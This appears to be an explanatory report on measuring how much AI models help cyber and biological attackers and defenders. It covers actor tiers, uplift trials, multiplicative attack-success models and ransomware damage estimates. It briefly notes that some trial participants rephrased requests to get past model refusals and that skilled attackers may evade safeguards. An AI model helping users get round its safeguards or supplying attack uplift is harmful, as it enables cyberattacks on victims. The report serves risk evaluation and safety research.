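# Choosing the reference actor when measuring AI uplift for attackers and defenders

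## What is AI uplift, and who are the possible reference actors?

AI uplift is the difference that access to an AI system makes to what someone can do. Researchers have measured it for programmers, lawyers and customer-service staff. In security, the term usually refers to how much better an attacker gets at tasks such as breaking into a network or planning a biological attack when they have an AI model. Uplift can also be measured for defenders, who find and fix software flaws and respond to break-ins. AI companies and governments increasingly rely on these measurements when deciding whether a model is safe to release and what safeguards it needs.

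The result can depend heavily on who the "someone" is. In a trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, set 157 people hacking challenges and gave half of them leading AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest challenge, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Someone could fairly report that AI brings hacking within reach of amateurs, or that it adds little for people who already know computers, and both reports would describe the same models in the same months. (Most of the trial's estimates were statistically insignificant, so neither report would be very safe.)

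A hacking competition produced the opposite ranking. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reported that elite teams with AI achieved up to 4.1 times the output, while less skilled teams did worse. The figures come from Hack The Box, the company behind the contest, which has a commercial interest in the subject. In the contest, 120 teams using AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, competed against 958 teams without AI. The competition involved a different kind of AI and was not a randomised trial, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other.

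Most people want to use such numbers to determine whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and which of them gains first. Nobody can answer that without specifying which attacker, which defender, and what each of them already had. The problem is to work out how much the answer changes with those choices, and which choices make the comparison fair.

### A comparison with what would have happened anyway

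Uplift is the difference between what an actor achieves with a model and what the same kind of actor would have achieved without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the extra ability to cause harm that a model gives its user, beyond what conventional tools already allow. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same test to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, measuring uplift as what the model adds to an ordinary internet search, the open literature and community forums.

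A model may give no uplift when it prints a dangerous recipe that the user could have found in ten minutes with a search engine. It may give a lot of uplift by helping a beginner correct one mistake after another, even if nothing it prints is alarming.

Uplift is measured as either a difference or a ratio. If *p*₁ is the success rate with AI and *p*₀ is the success rate without it, difference uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀, in percentage points, and ratio uplift is *p*₁ / *p*₀. The two measures can rank actors differently. Suppose that AI raises amateurs' success rate from 2% to 10% and professionals' from 60% to 80%. Professionals gain more by difference (20 points versus 8), but amateurs gain more by ratio (5 versus about 1.33).

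Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it has no units, so it can be used to compare tasks that are scored differently. It breaks down when *p*₀ is zero, and they treat the resulting infinity as a warning that the model has made an incapable actor capable. That seems right in principle, but small trials will trigger the warning too easily, because even if none of 20 unaided people succeed, the true success rate could still be above 10%.

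### Three different things that people call a baseline

The reference actor is the kind of person, group or organisation whose performance researchers compare with and without AI, such as a biology student, a ransomware gang or a bank's security team. Some publications never specify it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, that companies' reports may place a model above the human average without stating how expert the humans were. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues study low-skill opportunistic attackers, reasoning that these stand to gain the most. That is a sensible choice for studying a worst case, but a study of novices alone cannot show that they gain more than anyone else.

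The control condition is what a study's comparison group is allowed to use. This is often the internet without AI, but some researchers give the group access to human experts or other software.

The tool baseline is the technology that evaluators assume the actor would have anyway, such as the tools of a stated year or last year's AI models. It can drift away from a study's control condition as the tools available outside the study change. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that publicly available agents of April 2026 could solve each hacking challenge from the trial of 157 people in under an hour, for less than $20 in all. A new model that also solves them would give enormous uplift compared with a control group that has only a search engine, but might give none to a novice who already has the April agents. Both measurements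 would be correct, because they compare the model with different tools.

The distinction between controls and baselines comes from *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with people who run uplift studies. A control is the comparison group within a study, while a baseline is the reference point for comparing uplift across studies or over time. One interviewee gave the example of Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, so a study of Copilot measures its effect relative to some earlier tool, even if nobody specifies which one.

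In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues approached 53 researchers, found through a literature search and then through referrals from one another, and conducted 16 interviews. These covered 16 studies, all but one of them randomised trials, with a median of 110 participants. Seven looked at misuse by attackers, and three will probably never be made public, for security or commercial reasons. The interviewees were mostly American. Only one worked at an AI company, which is a real gap because AI companies run some of the trials that bear on release decisions.

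### Attackers, from hobbyists to states

Cyber attackers differ in skill, money, time, staff and access. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, combines these in a single scale of operational capacity (OC). The scale was designed only to work out who could steal an AI model's trained parameters from its developer, but other researchers have since applied its tiers to cyberattacks in general.

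| Tier | Roughly comparable to | Time and budget for one operation | Starting position | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure | A hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | A professional hacker who works alone |
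| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months, up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | A well-known criminal hacking group |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, spies included | A year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover from a state | A standard operation by a foreign intelligence agency |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure that took decades to build | One of the few top-priority operations of a leading cyber power |

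The tiers classify operations, so one actor can appear in several. When an experienced hacker launches the same attack at random targets, the operation counts as OC1. A leading state can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year but reserves OC5 for a handful of priorities. RAND presents the tiers as thresholds along a continuum, but they are unevenly spaced. The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. OC3 includes both criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, who have little money or expertise but do have a valid login. They share a tier because defending against either costs about the same, but there is no reason to expect AI to help them equally.

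The tiers also start with very different capabilities. In 2024, RAND estimated the chance that a single operation would discover and use a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to its maker, against an ordinary technology company. The estimates were 20% or less for OC1, 20 to 40% for OC2, 60 to 80% for OC3 and more than 80% for the two state tiers. These are rounded expert judgements, and AI has advanced a lot since then.

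Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simpler scale in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, with four levels of individual experience from novice to expert. Apprentice-level hacking tasks require less than a year of experience, and expert-level tasks typically require ten years or more. This scale does not convert into OC tiers. An attack by one expert with a decade of practice, working alone for three weeks, is still roughly an OC2 operation. An AI model that performs at expert level gives an attacker the skill, but not the informants, legal cover and intercepted communications that a state has.

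For CBRN weapons, Gupta and colleagues define the attacker by education. The person standing in for a biological attacker must have completed at least one relevant college-level course, such as microbiology, but must not have completed an undergraduate major or minor in the life sciences. This excludes both complete beginners and biology graduates, so the results may not apply to either group.

### Defenders, from one analyst to a national agency

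RAND did not draw up a matching scale of defenders. The closest equivalent is a set of five security levels, each defined as the protection an organisation needs against the attacker tier with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapted these levels to the protection of AI companies' research secrets. According to the paper, most organisations that handle such secrets could reach the first two levels quickly. A company could probably reach the third without changing beyond recognition. The fourth and fifth would change how the organisation works and might require government help. The levels give some sense of which defenders could stop which attackers, but they don't specify who provides the protection.

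An individual analyst, who sifts alerts or examines suspicious files, is the closest counterpart to the lone hacker and the easiest defender to test, because one can time the work and count the errors. A small firm may have nobody whose job is security. Many small firms, clinics and town councils are trailing-edge organisations, which adopt security measures late and have few security staff. A large company has a security team and a budget, but also many old systems that it cannot change quickly. A software maker can protect every customer with one fix, provided that the customers install it. A national agency guards government networks and can draw on intelligence that no firm has.

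The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) says AI might help security teams, which are often overstretched, to detect threats, find and repair vulnerabilities, respond to incidents, check software and share intelligence. A firm with no security staff has nobody to use AI in these ways, so its uplift may depend almost entirely on what its suppliers do.

### How a randomised uplift trial works

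A randomised trial estimates uplift by randomly assigning who gets the AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one such trial, whose main measure of success was registered in advance. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, four fifths of them undergraduates. After safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI, 77 were randomly assigned to the AI group and 76 to an internet-only control group. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without human guidance in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, but the researchers blocked AI models on the control group's laptops and network. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI. Because assignment was random,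 the groups should differ systematically only in AI access, so any gap in success beyond what chance would produce can be attributed to the AI. In this trial, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the control group completed the core sequence of tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Control groups in trials of this kind are not entirely free of AI use. Four people in the control group admitted to using AI occasionally, though excluding them changed no conclusion. Participants also know whether they have a chatbot, so their expectations may affect how hard they try.

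Vaccaro and colleagues would add a third condition, in which the AI attempts the task alone. Without it, researchers cannot tell whether a person works better with AI or merely passes on the model's answer. This condition seems almost essential for cyber trials now that agents can finish whole hacking challenges by themselves.

### Stand-ins for people who do not volunteer

Ransomware gangs and intelligence services do not take part in experiments, so researchers use students, professionals or subject experts instead. Paskov and colleagues stress that these participants' motives, incentives and constraints differ systematically from those of real adversaries.

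Study volunteers stand in best for the least skilled attackers. An undergraduate with almost no laboratory experience differs from a novice attacker only in intent. Gupta and colleagues try to supply some of that intent by giving each participant a persona with a life history, a path to radicalisation and a motive. The task also needs a substitute, because researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon. Hong and colleagues had their participants produce a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that performance on such safe substitutes does not always predict performance on the dangerous task.

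Recruits are a weaker approximation of more capable actors. In an experiment for IARPA (2025), the research agency of the American intelligence services, 20 members of red teams, who attack systems to test them, each spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated company network. The experiment was meant to record how skilled attackers behave, not to test AI uplift. These are good recruits, but two days of one person's time is far less than an OC3 operation, which takes ten professionals several months, or an OC4 operation, which takes a hundred people a full year.

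Defenders are easier to find than attackers, because they work openly and their employers may want to know how much AI helps them. The main obstacle to studying them is cost. One of Paskov's interviewees used law students in a study of legal work because practising lawyers were too expensive, and the same is probably true of experienced security staff.

For the state tiers, researchers can fall back on expert estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds nine attack scenarios around attackers from different OC tiers and sets the tool baseline at little or no AI use. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates at scale. Murray and colleagues found that AI did not consistently favour low-tier or high-tier attackers, and they advise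 against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

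## Why does the same AI system help some actors more than others?

A cyberattack usually takes several steps, and an attacker who fails at one of them may get nothing. They might need to break into a network, run malicious code there, gain administrator rights, reach the machines that matter and encrypt the files on them. If *p*ᵢ is the chance of succeeding at step *i*, given success at every earlier step, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

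*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Because the probabilities of success at each step multiply, help with each step can benefit one attacker a lot and another hardly at all. In an invented example, an attack has five necessary steps. A novice succeeds at each step 20% of the time, a criminal 70% and a state 95%. AI raises these rates to 50%, 85% and 97%.

| Attacker (invented) | Success per step, without and with AI | Whole attack without AI | Whole attack with AI | Difference uplift | Ratio uplift |
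|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.2 → 0.5 | 0.03% | 3.1% | 3.1 points | 98 |
| Criminal | 0.7 → 0.85 | 16.8% | 44.4% | 27.6 points | 2.6 |
| State | 0.95 → 0.97 | 77.4% | 85.9% | 8.5 points | 1.1 |

The novice has the largest relative gain. Their chance of success rises almost a hundredfold, but only to about 3%. The criminal's chance rises by the most percentage points.

### Floors and ceilings

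The novice's success rate starts near zero. Suppose that AI helps with only one of the five steps, raising the novice's chance of completing it from 0.2 to 0.5. Their overall success rate rises from 0.03% to 0.08%. That more than doubles their chances, but a trial with 100 novices in each group would probably record no successes, and the researchers might conclude that the AI was useless. Similar help with one step raises the criminal's overall success rate from 16.8% to 20.4%, which a large trial could detect. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues may have had this problem, since so few participants in either group completed the core tasks.

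The state has little room to improve. With five equal steps, a small gain at every step raises overall success by about 5*p*⁴ times as much, where *p* is the chance of success at each step. One percentage point of help at every step therefore adds about 0.008 points to the novice's overall success, 1.2 to the criminal's and 4.1 to the state's. The state gains the most from each point, but it can gain at most five points per step before success is certain. The criminal gains the most when uplift is measured as the difference in overall success, because they are skilled enough for extra help to lead to more finished attacks and still have plenty of room to improve.

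Some ceilings come from the test and have little to do with ability. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a field experiment on ways of training people to work with AI. On one task, 68% of participants scored 20 out of 20, so the scores could hardly have shown a benefit from the training. Generous marking made this worse, as an AI marker gave an average of 17.3 while human raters gave 11.8. A hacking trial with easy challenges could similarly make it look as if AI doesn't help experts.

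Whether an actor is near the floor or the ceiling also depends on the task. A professional near the ceiling on a beginner's exercise may be near the floor when attacking a well-defended bank. This might partly explain why Aguirre and colleagues saw a larger gain for novices on their easiest challenge, and it is a reason not to assume that novices would also gain most on hard ones. An expert who already succeeds every time can still use AI to attack faster or more often, which a success rate does not measure.

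### Steps that AI does not help with

The example assumes that AI helps with every step. If AI raised the success rate of four of the novice's steps to 1 and left the fifth at 0.2, the novice would succeed only 20% of the time. Overall success can never exceed the success rate of the weakest necessary step, so the size of the uplift depends heavily on whether AI helps with that step.

Computer worms, which spread from machine to machine by themselves, are a good example. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, argue that the main obstacle to a destructive worm is getting an "elite exploit", an attack on widely used software that needs no action by the user and gives the attacker extensive control. The other tasks are much easier, many by a factor of ten or more. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked such exploits from the US National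 Security Agency. Within two months, attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, which caused roughly $1 billion and $10 billion in damage. This is fairly strong evidence that the exploit was the bottleneck, but weaker evidence that the same is true for amateurs, because states were behind both attacks.

An AI that writes exploits would greatly help a hacker who can do every other part of an attack, but it would help a state that already has its own exploits much less. Halstead and Righetti considered a scenario in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. In their model, this raises expected damage from the first major worm by roughly $1–10 billion a year. The inputs came partly from a survey with only 17 to 21 respondents per wave, who disagreed a lot about what mid-tier hackers can do and whether states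 would want to release a worm. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both forecasts conservative because they predate Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was much better at developing exploits.

Other bottlenecks have little to do with technical skill. Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts about groups that attack small firms with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Many of these groups are affiliates, which rent the malware from a larger gang. Some experts thought the hardest part of becoming an affiliate was getting a gang to accept you. LockBit, once the most active of these gangs, asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin. Another bottleneck is getting victims to pay. Only about 30% do, and this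 depends largely on their finances, backups and company policy. AI might make the threats more persuasive, but victims without the money still couldn't pay.

Attackers can sometimes get around a bottleneck by taking another route. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who can get into a network either by phishing (tricking someone with a fraudulent message) or by exploiting a software flaw. If the two routes are independent and have probabilities *p* and *q* of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). For two routes with a 30% chance each, that is 51%. Skilled attackers presumably know more routes, so they depend less on whether AI helps with any particular one.

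### Using the output and checking it

*AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025) argues that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts when a task needs little judgement, and widens it when a task needs a lot. Experts define the problem more clearly, notice mistakes and give targeted corrections, while novices tend to accept the first answer or start again. On this account, the ability to judge the output matters most, because skilful prompting cannot help someone who does not recognise a wrong answer.

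In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) saw similar habits among 20 professionals. Experts more often broke the work into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often copied and pasted, delegated to the AI and checked its output superficially. But the ways of working that preserved people's understanding also tended to make it harder to finish the task. An expert's caution might therefore look like a disadvantage in a trial that counts only completed tasks, especially if the time limit is short.

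AI users can also misjudge how well they have done. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reviews two preregistered experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, on logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. In the first, AI raised scores by about three points, but participants overestimated their scores by about four points.

Expertise probably matters less when the attacker finds out about mistakes quickly. A novice can see right away whether an exploit gives access to a test machine, so they can keep trying without understanding why the last attempt failed. But inside a real company's network, each failed attempt might alert the defenders, and in biology a mistake may go unnoticed for weeks. Agents further reduce the expert's advantage when they can test their own work, because the user no longer has to check it.

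### Tools and staff the actor already has

AI gives little uplift when it replaces something the actor could already get. Murray and colleagues describe how cheaply a ransomware group can get its tools. A larger gang supplies the malware, and often the negotiators, for about 20% of the ransom. Free software packages contain ready-made exploits for many known flaws. A service that disguises malware from antivirus programs costs roughly $50 to $250 a month. A model that writes ransomware saves such a group some money, but probably doesn't make its attacks much more likely to succeed. It could make more difference to a lone novice whom no gang would accept.

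State agencies can use people instead of AI. An agency with a hundred specialists already has people who can read a foreign language, write malware and review both kinds of work. But specialists are expensive. If AI lets five people do the work of ten, the agency could run twice as many operations with the same staff, even if each operation is no more likely to succeed.

### Which attackers add the most harm?

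Neither kind of uplift takes account of how many attackers there are or how much damage they do. For a class of actors, a simple measure of added harm is

added harm = actors × attempts per actor × change in success rate × damage per success

Continuing the invented example, let one unit of damage be what a novice causes with one successful attack.

| Attackers (invented) | Actors | Attempts each per year | Change in success rate | Damage per success | Added harm per year |
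|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000 | 1 | 3.1 points | 1 | about 310 |
| Criminals | 500 | 10 | 27.6 points | 20 | about 27,600 |
| States | 10 | 20 | 8.5 points | 2,000 | about 34,000 |

The states now lead because each of their successes does so much damage, even though they have the smallest ratio uplift and less than a third of the criminals' difference uplift.

Their lead over the criminals is fragile. Any one of these changes would reverse it:

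- A successful state attack does 1,600 units of damage rather than 2,000.
- A successful criminal attack does 25 units rather than 20.
- There are 620 criminals rather than 500.
- AI raises the states' success per step to 0.966 rather than 0.97.

No trial could measure the last of these precisely enough to settle the matter.

The novices are much further behind. They would need to be 110 times as numerous, or do 110 times as much damage, to overtake the states. This sounds safely out of reach until one considers that AI can also change the number of attempts. Anterola and colleagues use a more general formula which allows for this:

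added harm = *N*₁*p*₁*h*₁ − *N*₀*p*₀*h*₀

Here *N* is the total number of attempts, *p* is the success rate and *h* is the damage per success, with 1 marking the world with AI and 0 the world without it. Suppose agents let each novice launch 109 attacks a year, about two a week, and nobody else launches more than before. The novices then add slightly more harm than the states. If AI instead doubles the criminals' attempts, the criminals add about 71,900 units of harm, more than twice as much as the states. An analyst who holds the number of attacks fixed will miss what may be the largest effect of cheap agents.

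The damage figures are also uncertain. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) says that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the total harm, and that the risk is often concentrated among a few highly capable actors. This supports a large damage term for the top tiers but doesn't establish its size. Even the total is very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024. With a tenfold range for the total, analysts are unlikely to know each class's share to within a quarter, roughly the precision needed to rank criminals and states in the example.

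### Putting numbers on real attackers

Murray and colleagues made the most detailed attempt so far to estimate these quantities in a December 2025 study led by the AI safety organisation SaferAI. The study models nine scenarios, from OC1 phishing to OC5 espionage. For each one, it multiplies four risk factors that AI can change: the number of actors, the attempts per actor per year, the probability of success and the damage per success.

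For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms by OC3 groups, the baseline without useful AI assumes 10 groups, 200 attempts each per year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success, or about $102 million of damage a year. These inputs are less precise than they look. The researchers reached the figure of 10 groups by starting with a guess of 700 ransomware affiliates and successively narrowing it to the fraction that were large enough, attacked firms of the right size, both stole and encrypted data, and got in through software flaws. They give a range of 1 to 40 groups.

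Murray and colleagues then estimated the four factors for attackers using AI. They tied these estimates to two hacking benchmarks, Cybench (competition challenges) and BountyBench (real software flaws). For the technical steps, they asked how likely an attacker would be to succeed with an AI that could solve every benchmark task up to a given difficulty. They considered the best AI of October 2025 and a hypothetical "saturated" AI that could reliably solve the tasks in both benchmarks.

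The nine human experts, out of 43 the researchers approached, answered these questions only for the small-firm ransomware scenario. They did so in a Delphi study, giving estimates, discussing their disagreements and then estimating again. According to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a summary of the project, the study of this one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

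The simulated experts also did the ransomware scenario, and their most likely values for its main steps show the mechanisms at work.

| Step in a ransomware attack on a smaller firm | No AI | AI of October 2025 | Saturated AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving between machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
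| Encrypting the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Getting paid | 30% | 34% | 30% |

The chance of success at the encryption step is already close to its maximum, so AI can add little there. AI also barely changes the chance of payment, which depends on the victim. Moderate gains at the other steps still add up. When the most likely values for every step before payment are multiplied, the AI of October 2025 raises the chance of a technically successful attack from 6.4% to about 11%. These figures are only illustrative, because Murray and colleagues warn against combining most likely values in this way, and the simulated estimates of success range from 0.4% to 15%.

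The steps that hold attackers back change as AI improves. The SaferAI summary, which uses the human estimates, reports that without AI these groups were more likely to fail at gaining privileges than at moving between machines, but that with the AI of October 2025 they were more likely to fail at moving between machines. A defender who studies only past attacks might therefore strengthen the wrong step.

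### Results for the nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 raised expected annual damage above the baseline.

| Scenario | Expected damage with AI of October 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 phishing to redirect invoices | Rises, by the largest ratio of the nine | One of the largest increases in the number of attacks |
| OC2 data theft with bought passwords | Rises | Many more attacks, but no better chance of success |
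| OC2 theft of logins for resale | Rises | Better chance of success |
| OC3 denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic | Rises | Better chance of success |
| OC3 ransomware, smaller firm | Rises | More groups attack and many more attacks succeed |
| OC3 ransomware, large firm | Falls | Better chance of success, but lower estimated ransoms |
| OC4 sabotage of a regional power company | Rises | Better chance of success |
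| OC4 sabotage of a major power company | Rises | Better chance of success, though little help yet with sophisticated exploits |
| OC5 espionage against a weapons maker | Falls | All four risk factors fall |

Murray and colleagues split the effect into three parts. Efficacy uplift is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. It was above 1 in every scenario except OC2 data theft and OC5 espionage. Volume uplift is the number of attacks with AI divided by the number without it, and it was largest for OC1 phishing and OC2 data theft. Target uplift is a shift by attackers to larger or better-defended victims, and it has no formula. The ransomware models showed no clear target uplift, because AI increased the number of groups attacking smaller firms but hardly increased the number attacking large ones. In the power-grid models, the number of attackers grew more for large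 companies than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks grew less.

No tier consistently gains more than the others, and none of the four factors dominates across the scenarios. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest driver. The simulated experts reasoned that launching more attacks also makes an actor easier for the police to find.

The two decreases probably shouldn't count as evidence that AI makes spies less effective. The simulated experts argued that the AI of the time would hinder skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same.

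The lack of a pattern across tiers is also hard to interpret. Comparing OC1 phishing with OC5 espionage, for example, changes the attacker, the target and the method all at once. The researchers also included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so it is not very surprising that most of them showed one. They reasonably left out unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, but this means the models cannot show AI enabling novices to do something entirely new. And because the scenarios are compared by ratio, a large increase for phishing might add less harm than a small one for sabotage.

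### How far to trust the estimates

The simulated experts may be too cautious. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected much larger increases in total damage, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. If the simulated experts were equally cautious about the other eight scenarios, even the two falls they estimated might actually be rises.

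The benchmarks fit some of the questions poorly. Neither tests whether AI can deceive people, yet the largest increase was for phishing. In a discussion of the SaferAI summary, one reader argued that experts would do better to estimate total damage directly, because the factors interact and the number of attacks could rise sharply once an attack became profitable enough. The project team replied that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation, and that they were working on adding more realistic tests and incident data. They had not yet checked the models against real incidents.

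The results for the October 2025 AI are also out of date. The saturated setting is probably a better guide to late 2026, and modeled damage is significantly higher in that setting. For the major power company, the simulated experts thought an AI at this level could probably help with real exploits, which the earlier AI could not do.

All nine models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. This may overstate how much the AI helps the lowest tiers, because respondents in Halstead and Righetti's survey thought that safeguards would mostly hold back less skilled attackers and that sophisticated attackers could get around them.

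Finally, the models leave out defenders who use AI. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, which may be right for small firms but is less obvious for large software companies. The omission could matter a great deal, because a defender needs to stop an attack at only one step. In the invented example, AI raised the criminals' success rate from 16.8% to 44.4%. Defenders could cancel that gain by reducing the criminals' chance of success at a single step from 0.85 to 0.32.

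## Who gains more at hacking tasks, novices or skilled people?

With the chatbots of 2025, novices probably gained more at hacking tasks than skilled people did, although the evidence is weak and the results of one large competition seem to show the opposite. The agents of 2026 have made the question less useful, because they can finish many of the same tasks no matter who instructs them.

### A trial with two tiers of skill

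The most direct evidence is the trial of 157 people by Aguirre and colleagues at RAND. AISI commissioned it because researchers knew little about how AI changes the threat from attackers below expert level. RAND sorted the participants into novices and technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Nearly all of them would probably count as OC1 on the OC scale, so the trial is not good evidence of what AI does for professional attackers.

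Participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains, each a series of questions that led them through an attack from beginning to end. The chains covered network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The AI group used AI models as chatbots, not as agents.

AI raised completion by 18 points for novices and 5 points for technical participants, and these gains came from the easiest chain. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder chains. Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast.

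Both comparisons favour novices, but RAND calls this "limited evidence", and a rough calculation shows why. If the four groups (two tiers, with and without AI) had about 39 people each, and about half of each group finished the easiest chain, the margin of error on each tier's uplift would be about 22 points, which is more than the novices gained. The claim that novices gain *more* is even less certain, because it depends on the gap between two uncertain differences. That gap is 13 points, with a margin of error that would be about 31. A trial would need roughly 1,900 people, twelve times as many as RAND recruited, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

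Another problem with the speed figures is that they compare only the people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished. If it helped some slow people finish, they lowered the AI group's average speed. The true speed-up could therefore be larger than 2.2 for novices, whose completion rate seems to have risen the most.

Almost everyone made little or no progress on the harder chains, so those results do not show that the chatbots were useless there. If none of 39 novices with AI finish a chain, that result is consistent with an AI that does nothing and with one that raises their success rate from 0.1% to 7%. The difference would matter a great deal across thousands of would-be attackers.

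In the partial-progress results, AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, rather than an equal boost at every step. If they are right, AI may increase the number of people who make a serious attempt more than it increases each attempt's chance of success. Consistent with this, they recommend that AI companies avoid enabling new would-be attackers and that security teams expect attackers to be more persistent.

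Refusals also lowered the AI group's results. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift from a model with safeguards. That is appropriate for estimating how much a public chatbot helps the average user, but it understates how much the same model would help without its safeguards. It is unclear whether refusals narrowed or widened the gap between novices and technical participants. Technical participants may have been better at rephrasing requests, but novices who asked elementary questions may have met fewer refusals.

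### Novices who understood programs as fast as experts

*Decompiling the Synergy* (2026) gives a clearer result on a narrower skill, reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. Attackers use it to break software protections, and defenders use it to analyse malware. A team from Arizona State University, the University of Padua and the French engineering school EURECOM recruited 48 people, 24 who classified themselves as novices and 24 as experts. Each person solved one challenge with an AI assistant and one without it. The researchers could therefore compare people with themselves, which removes the large differences in ability between people and makes a small study more informative.

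With AI, the novices' rate of understanding rose by about 98%, matching that of the experts, whose rate did not change significantly. The novices must therefore have worked at about half the experts' speed without AI. They were probably some way above complete beginners, who might not have understood the programs at all.

With the AI's help, the experts recognised well-known algorithms two to three times as fast, but they often spent the time they saved on unfamiliar parts of the program. In about 20% of sessions, participants chased a problem that the AI had hallucinated, such as a nonexistent software flaw, and took up to twice as long as a result. Experts were among the worst affected. Of the assistant's features, only vulnerability spotting was associated with lower understanding, and attackers would presumably want to use that feature most.

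That part of the result is probably out of date. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test of an OpenAI model from 2026, reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices. An expert might gain a lot from a model that finds real flaws instead of imaginary ones. The finding about novices seems more likely to last, because it depends on AI explaining code, which the models could already do well.

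### A competition that seems to show the opposite

According to the headline of Mitchell's report on the Hack The Box competition, AI helps elite teams and hinders rookies. The three-day contest had 36 challenges in nine technical areas. In the company's own account, *Stop hiring like it's 2025*, however, who gains more depends on the measure.

Measured by solved challenges, weaker teams seem to gain more from AI. Hack The Box says that AI helped lower-ranked teams solve meaningfully more. Across all active teams, the solve rate with AI was 3.2 times the rate without it, but among the top 5% the ratio was only 1.7 (27% of challenges against 16%). The RAND and EURECOM studies found a difference in the same direction. However, a larger ratio doesn't necessarily mean a larger increase in solved challenges. If the typical human-only team solved 3% of challenges, a ratio of 3.2 would add fewer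 than 7 percentage points, compared with 11 for the top teams.

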